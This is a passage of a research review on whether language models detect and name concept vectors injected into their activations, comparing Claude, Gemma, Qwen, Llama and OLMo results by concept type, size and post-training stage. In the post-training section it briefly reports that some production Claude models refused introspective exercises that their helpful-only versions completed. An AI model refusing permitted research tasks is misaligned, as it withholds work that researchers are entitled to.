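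Lindsey had the impression that Opus 4.1 did best with abstract concepts, especially those with some emotional tone. To test this, he made 50 concept vectors for each of five categories and injected them at the best layer with strength 2.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Abstract nouns | justice, peace, betrayal, tradition |
| Concrete nouns | hats, radios, keys, bridges |
| Verbs | laughing, sinking, sculpting |
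| Countries | Ireland, Peru, Vietnam |
| Famous people | Marie Curie, Plato, Elvis Presley |

The introspection rate was highest for abstract nouns, but it was above zero in every category, so the ability isn't limited to one kind of word. The ranking of the categories is less certain. If each category had 50 trials, as Lindsey's other conditions did, rates of 30% and 20% would mean 15 and 10 successes, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Lindsey also used only one strength, and the best strength varies between concepts, so a category whose vectors suit strength 2 would have an advantage that might disappear at strength 4.

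The way he made the vectors may also affect which concepts are noticed. He subtracted the average for a set of baseline words, most of which stand for physical things, such as desks and pottery. The vector for "justice" therefore contains both what is specific to justice and whatever distinguishes abstract words from concrete ones. Opus 4.1 may partly be responding to this general abstractness. Subtracting the average for abstract nouns instead would remove what they have in common.

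### Random and reversed vectors

Random vectors don't come from any concept, so they test whether length alone is enough for detection. Opus 4.1 reported only 9 of 100 random vectors that were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and it reported no shorter ones. Random vectors therefore had to be two to four times as long as the most effective concept vectors before the model reported any.

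Reversed concept vectors, by contrast, were about as effective as ordinary ones at strength 4. A reversed "bread" vector points away from bread but not towards anything with an obvious name.

A vector therefore doesn't need to stand for a nameable concept to be noticed, but it seems to help if it lies along a line the model uses for concepts. The reversed "bread" vector lies on the line for bread. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any particular concept's line.

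When Opus 4.1 reported detecting a random or reversed vector, it still named a concept, such as "mirror", "water", "home", "Pennsylvania" or "awareness", with no visible pattern. Lindsey couldn't judge whether these names were correct because he didn't know what the vectors meant to the model. He suspects that the model made the names up, but he says the detection may have been genuine.

### Garlic, silk and irony in Gemma

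Macar and colleagues found that Gemma3-27B detected some of their 500 concepts almost every time and others never. The median detection rate was 30%, and the table shows examples from both ends of the range.

| Concept | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Garlic | 100% |
| Chocolate | 99% |
| Trees | 97% |
| Bread | 91% |
| Irony, karma, scepticism | 0% |
| Silk, mirrors, pillows, monuments | 0% |

Chance can't explain these differences. With 100 trials per concept, the standard error of each rate is at most five percentage points. The concepts also ranked in much the same order whichever trial number the prompt gave (the average rank correlation was 0.88).

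The concepts that Gemma detected best tend to be concrete, distinctive and rich in sensory detail, like thunderstorms and scorpions. Those it never detected include abstract ideas, but also physical things with less distinctive associations, such as pillows.

Gemma's answers suggest that it can miss a concept in more than one way. With the "silk" vector, it denied detecting a thought and described "a normal, empty starting point for a conversation". Nothing in its answer related to silk. The "irony" vector affected the answer even though Gemma again denied detecting a thought. Gemma said the situation made it feel "a bit like a character in a philosophical joke".

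Macar and colleagues suggest that the model treats a concept like irony as a natural continuation of its own reasoning. The conversation is about a machine examining its own mind, so irony and scepticism fit in, whereas garlic stands out. To test this, a researcher could ask about injected thoughts during a conversation about cooking, where garlic should be harder to detect. The explanation doesn't work for silk or pillows, which are as unrelated to the conversation as garlic is.

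### What predicts detection in Gemma

Macar and colleagues looked for properties of a concept vector that predict how often Gemma detects it. The best single predictor was the vector's position along the line from the average vector for poorly detected concepts to the average vector for well detected ones.

| Property of the concept vector | Rank correlation with detection rate |
|---|---|
| Position along the line | 0.61 |
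| Ease of verbalising | 0.37 |
| Strongest push towards any token | 0.09 |
| Length | −0.15 |

Ease of verbalising is how much a concept's vector raises the logit of the concept's own word when the researchers apply the vector directly to the model's output. They could measure it for the 419 concepts whose name is a single token. If Gemma reported injections because some vectors are easy to turn into words, ease of verbalising should have been the best predictor of detection. The researchers also turned the vectors of poorly detected concepts towards the nearest word in the output, and detection didn't rise.

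The 0.61 is partly a result of fitting, because the researchers used the detection rates to find the line. A better test is to predict detection rates for concepts left out of the fitting. A regression on the whole vector explained 44% of the variation in these rates, so the vector's direction helps predict whether Gemma will detect it. Using the activations of 4,500 features in the layers after the injection raised this to 62%, so those layers evidently process the vector in ways that a weighted sum of its numbers can't capture.

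To find out what the line represents, the researchers measured where activations from different kinds of prompt fall along it.

| Kind of prompt | Average position |
|---|---|
| Concrete objects | +2,661 |
| Coding | +2,526 |
| Science | +2,339 |
| Questions about the model's identity | −2,477 |
| Abstract concepts | −2,777 |
| Self-correction | −3,468 |

The well-detected end of the line is also associated with words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other end with "confused" and "ambiguous". Macar and colleagues think that the line separates factual content from vague or uncertain content, and that factual concepts produce a sharper anomaly when they appear out of context.

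Questions about the model's identity fall at the same end as abstract concepts, and the detection prompt is a question about the model's own mind. The residual stream may therefore already lie towards that end when the injection starts. A further push that way, such as towards irony, would be less out of place than a push towards garlic, which fits the idea that irony blends into the conversation.

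Abstractness doesn't always prevent detection in Gemma. The researchers removed the line from the vectors of well detected concepts and looked for the main differences that remained. One difference ran from animals, such as eagles, to abstract ideas, such as causality. Injecting this direction could trigger detection whether it pointed toward the animals or toward the abstract ideas.

### Why Claude and Gemma might disagree

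The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that Claude and Gemma were trained differently, so the same directions may not be unusual in both models. Differences between the two experiments could also explain part of the conflict.

Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model names the concept, whereas the Gemma figures measure detection alone. Abstract nouns could have an advantage in naming, because a judge that accepts closely related words might accept "calm" or "harmony" for "peace", while fewer words are closely related to "keys". Opus 4.1 could then score higher on abstract nouns without detecting them more often.

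This can't explain Gemma's results for concepts such as irony and karma. A concept that Gemma never detects has an introspection rate of zero, however easy it is to name. Requiring Gemma to name the concept would also widen most of the relative gaps between concepts, because it correctly names the best detected concepts in 66% of its reports and the poorly detected ones in 47%. At those rates, a concept detected 95% of the time would have an introspection rate of about 63%, and one detected 10% of the time would have a rate of about 5%.

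Vector length could also explain why Claude detects abstract nouns better, but probably not why Gemma detects concrete ones better. Neither study scaled its vectors to a common length, so if Claude's vectors for abstract nouns are longer than those for concrete nouns, a strength of 2 gives the abstract nouns a stronger injection. In Gemma, longer vectors tend to lie towards the poorly detected end of the line (a correlation of −0.37), where abstract prompts also fall. Abstract concepts may therefore have received stronger injections in Gemma too, and still been poorly detected.

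Also, the researchers chose irony, karma and scepticism to illustrate the undetected group, while Lindsey's category contains words such as "duty", "victory" and "freedom". Running his five lists on Gemma, with vectors of equal length and separate scores for detection and naming, would show how much of the conflict is real.

### Size and direction in smaller models

Zou and colleagues also found large differences between concepts, although their task required models to locate each injection rather than name its concept. They scaled every injection to the same fraction of the residual stream's norm, so unequal strengths can't explain these differences.

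They examined how the gate heads, the attention heads that influence whether a model reports an injection, respond to different concepts. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position, and the match determines how much information it fetches from there. An injection changes the key, which changes the score for that position by

Δs = |Δk| |q| cos θ / √d

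Here Δk is the change in the key, q is the query, θ is the angle between them, and d is the number of dimensions. Even a large change has no effect on the score if it is at right angles to the query.

The table shows how much larger each quantity was for concepts the models located well than for concepts they located badly. The last two columns describe the values, which are the information the head fetches.

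| Model | Size of key change | Match with query | Size of value changes | Match with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.22 times | 1.80 times | 1.12–1.22 times | 1.49–3.85 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.08 times | 1.20 times | 1.04–1.08 times | 1.13–1.48 times |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.14 times | 1.55 times | 1.09–1.18 times | 1.37–2.90 times |

In all three models, the two groups of concepts differed more in direction than in size. The comparison may understate how much the groups differ, because Zou and colleagues took the badly located concepts from 3,000 words that had already passed a first round of screening.

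They also removed the five largest components of the value changes from each gate head's output. This reduced reports almost as much as removing the value changes completely, so these components help cause the reports. They didn't directly alter the match between keys and queries. Doing so would test whether that match determines which concepts a model can locate.

### The part of a vector that a model can put into words

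In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied which part of a concept vector allows a model to name the concept. They introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds a direction at a given layer that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later:

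v = Jᵀu

Here u is the direction at the last layer that raises the token's logit. The matrix J describes how a small change at the given layer affects the last layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later positions. Averaging picks out directions that tend to lead to the word in many contexts, so the model could say the word if the context called for it.

The researchers' main model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They made concept vectors with Lindsey's method and approximated each one as a sum of 16 of these word directions. The sum typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, or about a quarter of its length. They injected the sum and the rest of the vector separately, scaled to the same size, while the model read a question about injected thoughts.

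The sum made the model name the concept nearly as often as a single word direction did. The remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength. Its effect could have come from later layers activating the word direction in response, so the researchers repeated the test while holding that direction at its normal level. The remainder's effect then almost disappeared.

About 93% of the vector lies outside the word directions, and this part contributes almost nothing to naming. That result is more informative than the effect of the word directions, which were bound to affect naming because the lens selects them for their effect on the model's words.

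This doesn't show which part of the vector makes a model notice the injection. Gurnee and colleagues had already written in the model's answer that it detected a thought, so the model only had to supply the word. Injecting the remainder alone and asking Lindsey's original question would test detection. If the model still said it detected a thought, detecting and naming would depend on different parts of the same vector.

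### Apples

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the detection mechanism is "content-agnostic", meaning that models detect that something is unusual without access to what it is. They think models name the right concept because the injection makes them inclined to talk about it.

Part of the evidence comes from models' wrong guesses. Across 821 concepts, Qwen3-235B reported a thought and named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times. It said "apple" in 3,542 of these answers (74.8%), followed by "dog" at 6%. "Apple" was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%.

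"Apple" seems to be Qwen's default example of a word. Without an injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but only 2.4% when asked to "Pick a random word". Llama gives "apple" only 0.01% when asked to name a word, and gives "Cloud" a higher probability, so its wrong guesses need another explanation. The detection prompt alone doesn't make "apple" likely in Qwen either, since without an injection its probability never rose above 0.014% at any layer.

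The wrong guesses other than apples also follow a pattern. Lederman and Mahowald compared these guesses from Qwen with the injected concepts, using published ratings of how people perceive words. The guesses were more concrete (4.06 against 3.70 on a five-point scale) and more pleasant (6.59 against 5.79 on a nine-point scale). Llama's guesses differed in the same directions. Both models seem to default to naming common, pleasant, physical things.

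Lederman and Mahowald reason that if a model had access to the content, its mistakes should resemble the injected concept, such as "onion" for garlic. However, they told their judge to be extremely lenient when deciding whether a name was correct, and they acknowledge that it was sometimes too permissive. The judge could therefore have marked "onion" as correct, which would leave mostly unrelated words among the wrong guesses. The large share of "apple" guesses still shows that Qwen often has no usable information about the concept, but the lack of related mistakes is weaker evidence of this than it seems.

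Zou and colleagues conclude from their control with random vectors that the mechanism responds to what was injected, not merely to the fact that something was. This is compatible with the previous finding, though the two appear to conflict, because a model can detect some directions and not others without being able to name any of them.

### Changing naming more than detection

If detecting and naming depend on different mechanisms, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other as much. Lederman and Mahowald tried this by giving the model a hint. They replaced the model's prewritten reply before the detection question, normally "Ok.", with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." Without an injection, both models still had no false positives, so an odd word in the conversation wasn't enough to make them report a thought.

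With an injection, the hint increased naming more than detection at every layer.

| Model | Largest gain in detection rate | Largest gain in introspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 22.7% to 34.1% (L75) | 6.1% to 23.8% (L35) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.7% to 36.5% (L40) | 8.1% to 17.4% (L40) |

In Llama at L40, the hint raised the share of reports that named the right concept from 28% to 48%. An increase is expected, since the hint contains the word. Naming can therefore use information from outside the activations, and this information helps detection less. Detection also rose, so naming and detection aren't fully independent. Giving one word as the hint and injecting another would show how often the models simply repeat the hint.

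Stopping the injection at the end of the user's question hardly changed Qwen's detection rate, but it made Qwen mention the injected concept much less often when the injection was at L50 or later. At those layers, naming the concept depends on the vector continuing to push the model towards the word while it writes.

For injections at L20 to L40, stopping the injection early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. This range includes the early layers where Qwen's reports about itself differed most from its reports about another model, which is where the case for introspection is strongest. Continued injection can't explain how Qwen names the concept at these layers, so some information about the concept must carry over from the question to the answer.

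In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues present competing evidence that models have access to the content of an injection. They found that information a model stored during an injection could later distinguish the injected concept from others on a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection's effects can persist even if the detection mechanism has no access to them.

These lasting effects can be selective. When Gurnee and colleagues injected the word direction for "lightning" into Claude Sonnet 4.5 only during the user's question, the model first mentioned lightning at the point in its answer where a name was called for. The injection therefore did more than make the model likelier to say the word at every point, but this result doesn't show that the model used the concept to decide whether there had been an injection.

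### When the guess appears

Lederman and Mahowald also measured how many words into its answer Qwen first named a concept. They injected concepts at four early layers and at strengths 5 and 6, and kept the injection running throughout. Wrong guesses, including "apple", appeared after about 12 words on average. Correct names appeared after about 15 words with injection at L20 and about 43 with injection at L35.

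For injections at layer 35 and strength 6, a judge read each answer one word at a time. In many answers, it was clear from the first token whether the model was reporting a thought. Wrong names for the concept tended to appear after that, and correct names later still.

Their explanation is that Qwen first reports that something is unusual and then says "apple", unless the injection has enough time to push it towards the right word. The delay fits this explanation, but it would also fit a model that has some access to the concept and needs several sentences to identify it. Opus 4.1's answer to the "poetry" vector, described earlier, reads like the second case.

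Macar and colleagues' experiments on Gemma separate detecting from naming more directly. Resetting the gates, the features that promote the answer "No", reduced detection by about three quarters. It reduced forced identification, in which the answer already begins with "Yes", by only about a fifth, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Most of the information needed to name the concept therefore reaches the output without passing through the gates.

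Resetting the evidence carriers, the features that suppress the gates, had a more even effect, reducing detection by about two thirds and forced identification by about a third, to 38.3%. Some carriers are specific to a topic, so they may help the model both notice an injection and name the concept. This is hard to reconcile with a mechanism that carries no content, at least in Gemma. But the content could be lost by the time the gates respond, because many different concepts suppress the same gates.

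Gemma's forced identification rate of 57.7% is higher than its detection rate of about 39%, so it must be able to name some concepts in trials where it would normally deny an injection. Qwen more often reports an injection and then names the wrong concept.

### How a default guess can inflate a score

A model that often guesses "apple" will sometimes be right by accident. For example, a hypothetical model might report 40% of injections, whatever the concept. In 20% of those reports it names the concept because of the injection, and in another 60% it says "apple" by default.

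| Injected concept | Reports an injection | Share of reports with the right name | Introspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trumpets | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Apples | 40% | 80% | 32% |

The model is no better at identifying apples than trumpets, but its introspection rate for apples is four times as high. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting how often the model names a concept when they have injected a different one:

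corrected rate = P(names c | c injected) − P(names c | another concept injected)

In the example, the model says "apple" in 24% of trials with other concepts (60% of 40%). The corrected rate for apples is 32% − 24% = 8%, the same as for trumpets.

Qwen's two most common guesses, "apple" and "dog", could not match the injected word exactly because neither is among Lederman and Mahowald's 821 concepts. But the list includes "fruit", "cherry" and "lemon", and a lenient judge might accept "apple" for any of them.

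Claude models have default guesses too. An unreleased helpful-only version of Opus 4, trained to avoid refusals, most often named "apple" or "elephant" when it reported thoughts on control trials. Sonnet 4.5's most likely guess was also "elephant" when Gurnee and colleagues injected nothing and wrote the claim of detection for it. The Jacobian lens showed "elephant" among Sonnet 4.5's top words while it was still reading the question.

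The trial number alone can make Gemma give a false report. Macar and colleagues found that the label "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect a thought about apples, so they used only numbers from 1 to 10 in their main experiments. A study that injected "apples" under that label would record a success even if the vector had no effect.

If Opus 4.1 has similar defaults, they would favour concrete nouns in Lindsey's comparison, so they can't explain why the model did best with abstract nouns.

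## Do newer and more capable models detect more?

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest and most capable of the nine Claude models that Lindsey compared, reported and named injected concepts most often. Among the other seven, more capable models did not clearly do better. In open models, performance improves with size in some tests but not in others. Models with only a few billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) can detect injections under favourable conditions.

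### Nine Claude models

Lindsey tested these production models, from oldest to newest: Haiku 3, Sonnet 3, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5, a revised Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The newer models are mostly more capable, except that Opus 3 outperforms the 3.5 models in some areas.

Each model's score is its introspection rate minus its false positive rate, at the layer and strength where it did best. The best setting varies between models, so using one setting for all nine would have been unfair. The production models gave no false positives, so the subtraction didn't change their scores.

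Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected concepts most often, about 20% of the time. Some other models also succeeded, at lower rates, but their performance did not correlate strongly with capability. In the Transformer article *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Lindsey said "there's not a clear trend line."

If a model's age made no difference, the two newest of nine models would take the top two places one time in 36. But Opus 4.1 came out less than three months after Opus 4, and the two probably have much in common. If we count them as one model, the newest of eight came first, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

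The same two models also led in two of Lindsey's other experiments, so their lead probably doesn't depend on one task. One experiment tested whether models could distinguish an injected word from the text, and the other tested whether they accepted a prefilled word as intended. When he asked models what they were thinking about, these two and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept significantly more often than the rest. That question is easier because a model can answer it correctly just by being inclined to talk about the concept.

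More capable models showed no advantage in one experiment, in which all the models represented a word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to.

### What a "generation" combines

Lindsey warns that his set of models is not well controlled. The Claude models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which differences affect detection.

| Difference | How it might affect detection | Comparison that would isolate it |
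|---|---|---|
| Size | A larger model may have more features that respond to an injection | Several sizes with the same data and post-training |
| Pretraining data | Newer text may contain more about how language models work | Models of one size trained on different data |
| Post-training | It may make a model more or less willing to report a thought | Several post-trained versions of one base model |

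The release date has no effect of its own, but it is a proxy for all three because newer models usually differ from older ones in every row of the table.

Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4 in the main experiment although both belong to the same generation, so being recent is not enough for a model to detect more. Size might explain the difference, since Opus is Anthropic's larger line, but Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models. Post-training also matters, because Lindsey's helpful-only variants gave different results from production models built on the same base.

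### How much could luck contribute?

Ten successes in 50 trials give a rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. The result is reasonably compatible with any true rate in that range.

Choosing the setting with the best result biases the reported detection rate upward. Lindsey tested four strengths and a number of layers. Suppose there were ten layers, making 40 settings, and the model had the same true detection rate at every setting. The table shows how often luck alone would produce a best result of 20% or more.

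| True rate at every setting | Chance that a given setting shows at least 20% | Chance that at least one of 40 does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 63% |
| 15% | 21% | over 99.9% |

A model with a true rate of 10% would thus reach 20% at its best setting more often than not, while one with a true rate of 5% would almost never do so. Choosing the best setting could plausibly have doubled the headline figure, but it couldn't have produced that figure if the true rate were zero.

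The calculation probably overstates the problem, because the settings were not equally good. Opus 4.1 mostly denied injections at low strength and became incoherent at high strength, and its detection rate peaked sharply at one layer. If only five of the 40 settings had a true rate of 10% and the rest were close to zero, the chance of a result of 20% or more would fall from 63% to 12%.

Other results suggest that the peak is real. The layer that worked best in the main experiment was also best for naming an injected word while copying a sentence. When Lindsey compared five categories of concept, he used that layer and strength 2 with new lists of words, and Opus 4.1 had some success in every category. Opus 4.1 also succeeded in 18% of 50 trials with the prompt that lets it discuss a concept of its choice. Lindsey doesn't specify the layer and strength for that test. If he kept his earlier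 choices, selection can't have inflated the 18%, though the interval is wide, at about 10% to 31%.

False positives are too rare to account for the result. With no false positives in 100 control trials, the true rate could still be up to about 3%, but that is well below 11%, the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.1's detection rate. If Lindsey ran 100 control trials on each of the nine production models, their average false positive rate is probably below 0.4%.

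The small samples are a bigger problem for comparisons between models. An experiment would need about 200 trials per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 20% from one of 10% at the usual 5% significance level.

They also weaken the evidence against a trend. Suppose an older model has a true detection rate of 4% and a more capable one has a rate of 8% (both figures are invented). In 50 trials each, the older model would detect at least as many injected concepts as the more capable one about a quarter of the time. Among models with such low rates, a steady improvement with capability could easily look like no trend.

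One remedy is to choose the layer and strength on one set of trials and measure the detection rate on another. Zou and colleagues did this with their smaller models, using separate calibration data. This prevents the selection from inflating the measured rate, though the chosen settings may still be poor.

### Claude models after Opus 4.1

Lindsey ran his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest model in the published comparison between generations is Opus 4.1, from August 2025. Anthropic has since released several more generations, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Nobody seems to have published comparable detection rates for these models.

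Later work on Claude has addressed different questions. Gurnee and colleagues' injections into Sonnet 4.5, for example, tested only whether the model could name the injected concept. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes another of Anthropic's experiments, in which replacing the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed its answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. The replacement affected the model's reasoning, but the changed answer doesn't show whether the model could have noticed the replacement.

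The 20% figure therefore describes models from mid-2025. Newer Claude models may do much better, but the first nine showed no clear trend, so there is little basis for estimating how much better. A change in post-training could also have made the newer models less willing to report a thought.

### One family in six sizes

Open models allow a better-controlled comparison, because companies often release several sizes of a model together. Two independent researchers tested the same six sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and got very different results.

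ostegm, in *Introspection at scale*, ran 24,600 trials at several layers and strengths, with four concepts: silence, fear, celebration and ocean. The prompt asked whether the model noticed anything unusual about its processing. The score is the share of injection trials in which the model detected and named the concept, minus the share of control trials that it failed.

bamdad, in *Same size, different mind*, used six concepts, one layer about 60% of the way through each model, and one strength, twice the length of the raw concept vector. Each size had 216 injection trials.

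| Parameters | ostegm: net score | ostegm: refusals | bamdad: named the concept | bamdad: said yes | bamdad: coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −34.8% | 19.8% | 0% | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 billion | −12.8% | 19.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 16.7% |
| 3 billion | +28.4% | 3.5% | 0% | 17.6% | 86.1% |
| 7 billion | +31.3% | 3.1% | 0% | 30.6% | 59.7% |
| 14 billion | +41.1% | 0.2% | 0% | 2.3% | 89.4% |
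| 32 billion | −48.8% | 43.9% | 0% | 47.2% | 94.4% |

The sharp fall at 32 billion parameters in ostegm's results comes mostly from the scoring. The model often refused to discuss its thoughts, and ostegm counted refusals as failures on control trials too, although a model that refuses has not reported an injection. Only 0.8% of the control trials it answered were false positives. Its net score becomes about +16% if refusals count as "no injection reported" and +20% if they are excluded, but both scores are still below that of the 14-billion-parameter model.

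Refusals also affect the bottom of the range. Without them, the score of the model with 1.5 billion parameters rises from −12.8% to +13.2%.

The rise from 3 to 14 billion parameters is more trustworthy, because these three models seldom refused. Between 7 and 14 billion, though, most of the improvement came from fewer false reports. Failures on control trials fell from 8.5% to 1.4%, while successes on injection trials rose from 39.8% to 42.4%.

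The results are also less precise than the large number of trials suggests, because the trials cover only four concepts. Averaged over those three models, the net score was 66.2% for silence and between 16.8% and 33.9% for the others. A judge might accept a vague description of a quiet or empty mind as a match for "silence", which would raise its score even when the model hadn't detected the concept. However, all four concepts had positive scores at each of the three sizes.

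bamdad's results show no trend in naming, since no size ever named the concept. At 32 billion parameters, though, the model said yes in 47.2% of injection trials and never without an injection. By the detection rate it was the best of the six, while by the introspection rate it was no better than the smallest.

Using one strength for every model also makes the sizes hard to compare. The smallest model gave a coherent answer in only about one trial in 200, so its score of zero shows only that the injection stopped it from answering. In an earlier run, bamdad's injections were too weak. They were roughly 4 to 18 times weaker than Lindsey's and barely changed the models' next-token probabilities. No model succeeded in that run, although all the control checks looked normal.

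The two studies use different prompts, concepts, layers and strengths, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. In both, though, size isn't the only factor. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has as many parameters as the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model but was trained further on code, outscored it in both studies. It reached +58.5% in ostegm's test and named the concept in 5 of 216 trials (2.3%) in bamdad's. bamdad gives a 95% interval of 1.4% to 2.8%, but a standard calculation that treats the trials as independent gives about 1% to 5%.

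### Can small models detect injections?

A model can seem unable to detect injections because small changes in the probability of "yes" may not show up in its answers. Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which at first appeared to detect nothing. Vogel injected a concept while the model processed the first user message and a prewritten reply, then removed the vector before asking about the injection. Injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.150% to 0.522%, according to the paper's summary.

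That is about three and a half times as likely, but the model would still answer "no" nearly every time. An experimenter counting answers would need roughly 4,000 trials per condition to find this difference reliably, and a 50-trial test would have about a 77% chance of recording no detections. Taken alone, a change this small could also be a general shift towards answering "yes".

A model that appears unable to detect injected concepts can detect them much more often with a better prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, a 32-billion-parameter model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work.

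As described earlier, even smaller models succeed when they only have to say where an injection was. Zou and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion parameters did worse than models with 4 and 12 billion, but the three models come from different families, so this doesn't rule out an effect of size. Hahami and colleagues found that accuracy rose with size within the Llama family, where the smallest model did no better than chance.

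Small models can also learn the task through training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report brief injections, even of concepts absent from its training. It performed only 7.5 percentage points worse on new concepts than on familiar ones. A model therefore does not need to be large to detect and name a concept, though size may still affect whether the ability appears without special training.

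Across model families, larger models don't consistently detect more. In *Introspection or entropy?*, two of the models whose answers shifted most on the detection question, relative to factual questions, had 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, while models with 7 and 32 billion had strongly negative scores on this measure. Lederman and Mahowald's best detection rate was higher for Qwen3-235B than for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. In *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, the same Llama model never succeeded at any of the four layers tested, all in its second half.

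Macar and colleagues report some evidence that larger models detect more injections. Qwen3-235B detected more than Gemma3-27B with several prompts, and a strict answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. They take this to suggest that detection is more robust in larger models. However, the two models come from different companies and differ in data and post-training as well as size. Gemma3-27B also did better than other open models of similar size, so something besides the number of parameters must affect performance.

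## How does post-training change detection?

Base models report injected thoughts about as often without an injection as with one. Post-training can make a model's reports depend on whether there was an injection. In the one model that researchers have tested stage by stage, this first happened during preference training. But post-training can also teach a model to deny having thoughts at all, which seems to stop it from reporting injections that it otherwise could.

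### Three versions of a Claude model

Lindsey tested Anthropic's production models, some base models, and unreleased helpful-only models. Each helpful-only model has the same base model as a production model, so any difference between the two must come from post-training. The helpful-only post-training aims to minimise refusals and puts less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty.

| Version | Without an injection | With an injection |
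|---|---|---|
| Production | No reports in 100 trials | Success in about 20% of trials at best, and less often in most models |
| Helpful-only | Frequent reports in some models | Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 clearly exceed their false positive rates |
| Base | Fairly frequent reports | No model's success rate exceeds its false positive rate |

Lindsey concludes that some older production models tend to avoid introspective exercises. A refusal counts as a failed trial. Their helpful-only versions refuse less and do better, which suggests that the production models had an ability they didn't show.

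The helpful-only training may also have strengthened the ability rather than uncovered it, because the two kinds of post-training differ in more than how they treat refusals. The weaker emphasis on honesty may also explain the false positives, since a model trained to please might play along when the user announces an experiment with injected thoughts. But playing along would produce reports on control trials too, so it can't explain why three helpful-only models succeeded more often than they gave false reports.

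The result for base models is less conclusive than it looks. Lindsey's score takes the introspection rate, which counts only reports that name the injected concept, and subtracts the false positive rate, which counts any reported thought on a control trial. Suppose a base model reports a thought in 40% of control trials and 60% of injection trials, and names the right concept in a third of its reports on injection trials. Its introspection rate is 20% and its score is −20 points, even though it reports thoughts more often when there is an injection. Researchers have to compare the two reporting rates directly to find out whether a base model can distinguish injection trials from control trials.

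### Gemma before and after post-training

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma3-27B. The base model reported an injected thought in 42.3% of control trials and in 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials at strengths up to 4, so its answers gave no information about whether a concept had been injected.

The released, post-trained version of Gemma detected about 38% of injections at strength 4, with no false positives. Post-training thus hardly changed how often the model reported real injections at that strength, but it eliminated false positives.

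A base model continues text plausibly, and the prompt says that half the trials contain an injected thought. This may be why the base model answered yes in about 40% of trials with an injection and about 40% of trials without one.

The prompt format probably didn't cause the base model's failure. The base model had never trained on Gemma's chat format, so it received the conversation as plain text with the speakers labelled "User" and "Assistant". But the post-trained model still gave no false positives when the researchers removed the chat format from its prompt. The researchers also took each model's concept vectors from its own activations, so the failure didn't come from using another model's vectors.

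Post-training also changed Gemma's internals. In the base model, replacing the output of any one layer's MLP or attention did not meaningfully affect detection, and the gates that promote "No" responded much less to injections than after post-training.

### The stage at which OLMo starts to discriminate

Google has released only the versions of Gemma from before and after post-training. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B also published the versions in between, which let Macar and colleagues test the model after each stage with Lindsey's 50 concepts.

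OLMo's post-training starts with supervised finetuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes next and trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

The base model and the SFT model both had high false positive rates. At layer 25 and strength 4, the SFT model's detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false positive rate, so injections made it less likely to report a thought. This may be partly because injections garbled some answers, which the judge counted as failures. After DPO, the false positive rate was close to zero and the detection rate was 9.8 points above it.

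Even after DPO, the model's ability to detect injected concepts is weak. It named the right concept in only 3.5% of injection trials, and about two thirds of its reports were vague or wrong.

### How preference training differs from imitation

SFT makes each example answer more probable and takes no account of other answers. DPO compares the two answers in a pair. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

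loss = −log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Here Δ is the change in the log probability of an answer since training began, σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and β is a constant, set to 0.1 in the researchers' standard run. The table uses invented values of Δ to show how the two methods differ.

| Δ(preferred) | Δ(rejected) | Change in SFT loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +5 | +5 | −5 | 0.69 |
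| +5 | −5 | −5 | 0.31 |

The last two rows count as equal progress under SFT. Under DPO, making both answers more probable does not count as progress, so the model has to learn how they differ.

To find out which part of DPO matters, the researchers trained OLMo's SFT version in several ways, each with the same 5,000 pairs. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate.

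| Training | Difference, in points | Introspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Another loss that contrasts the two answers | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO without comparison to the starting model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
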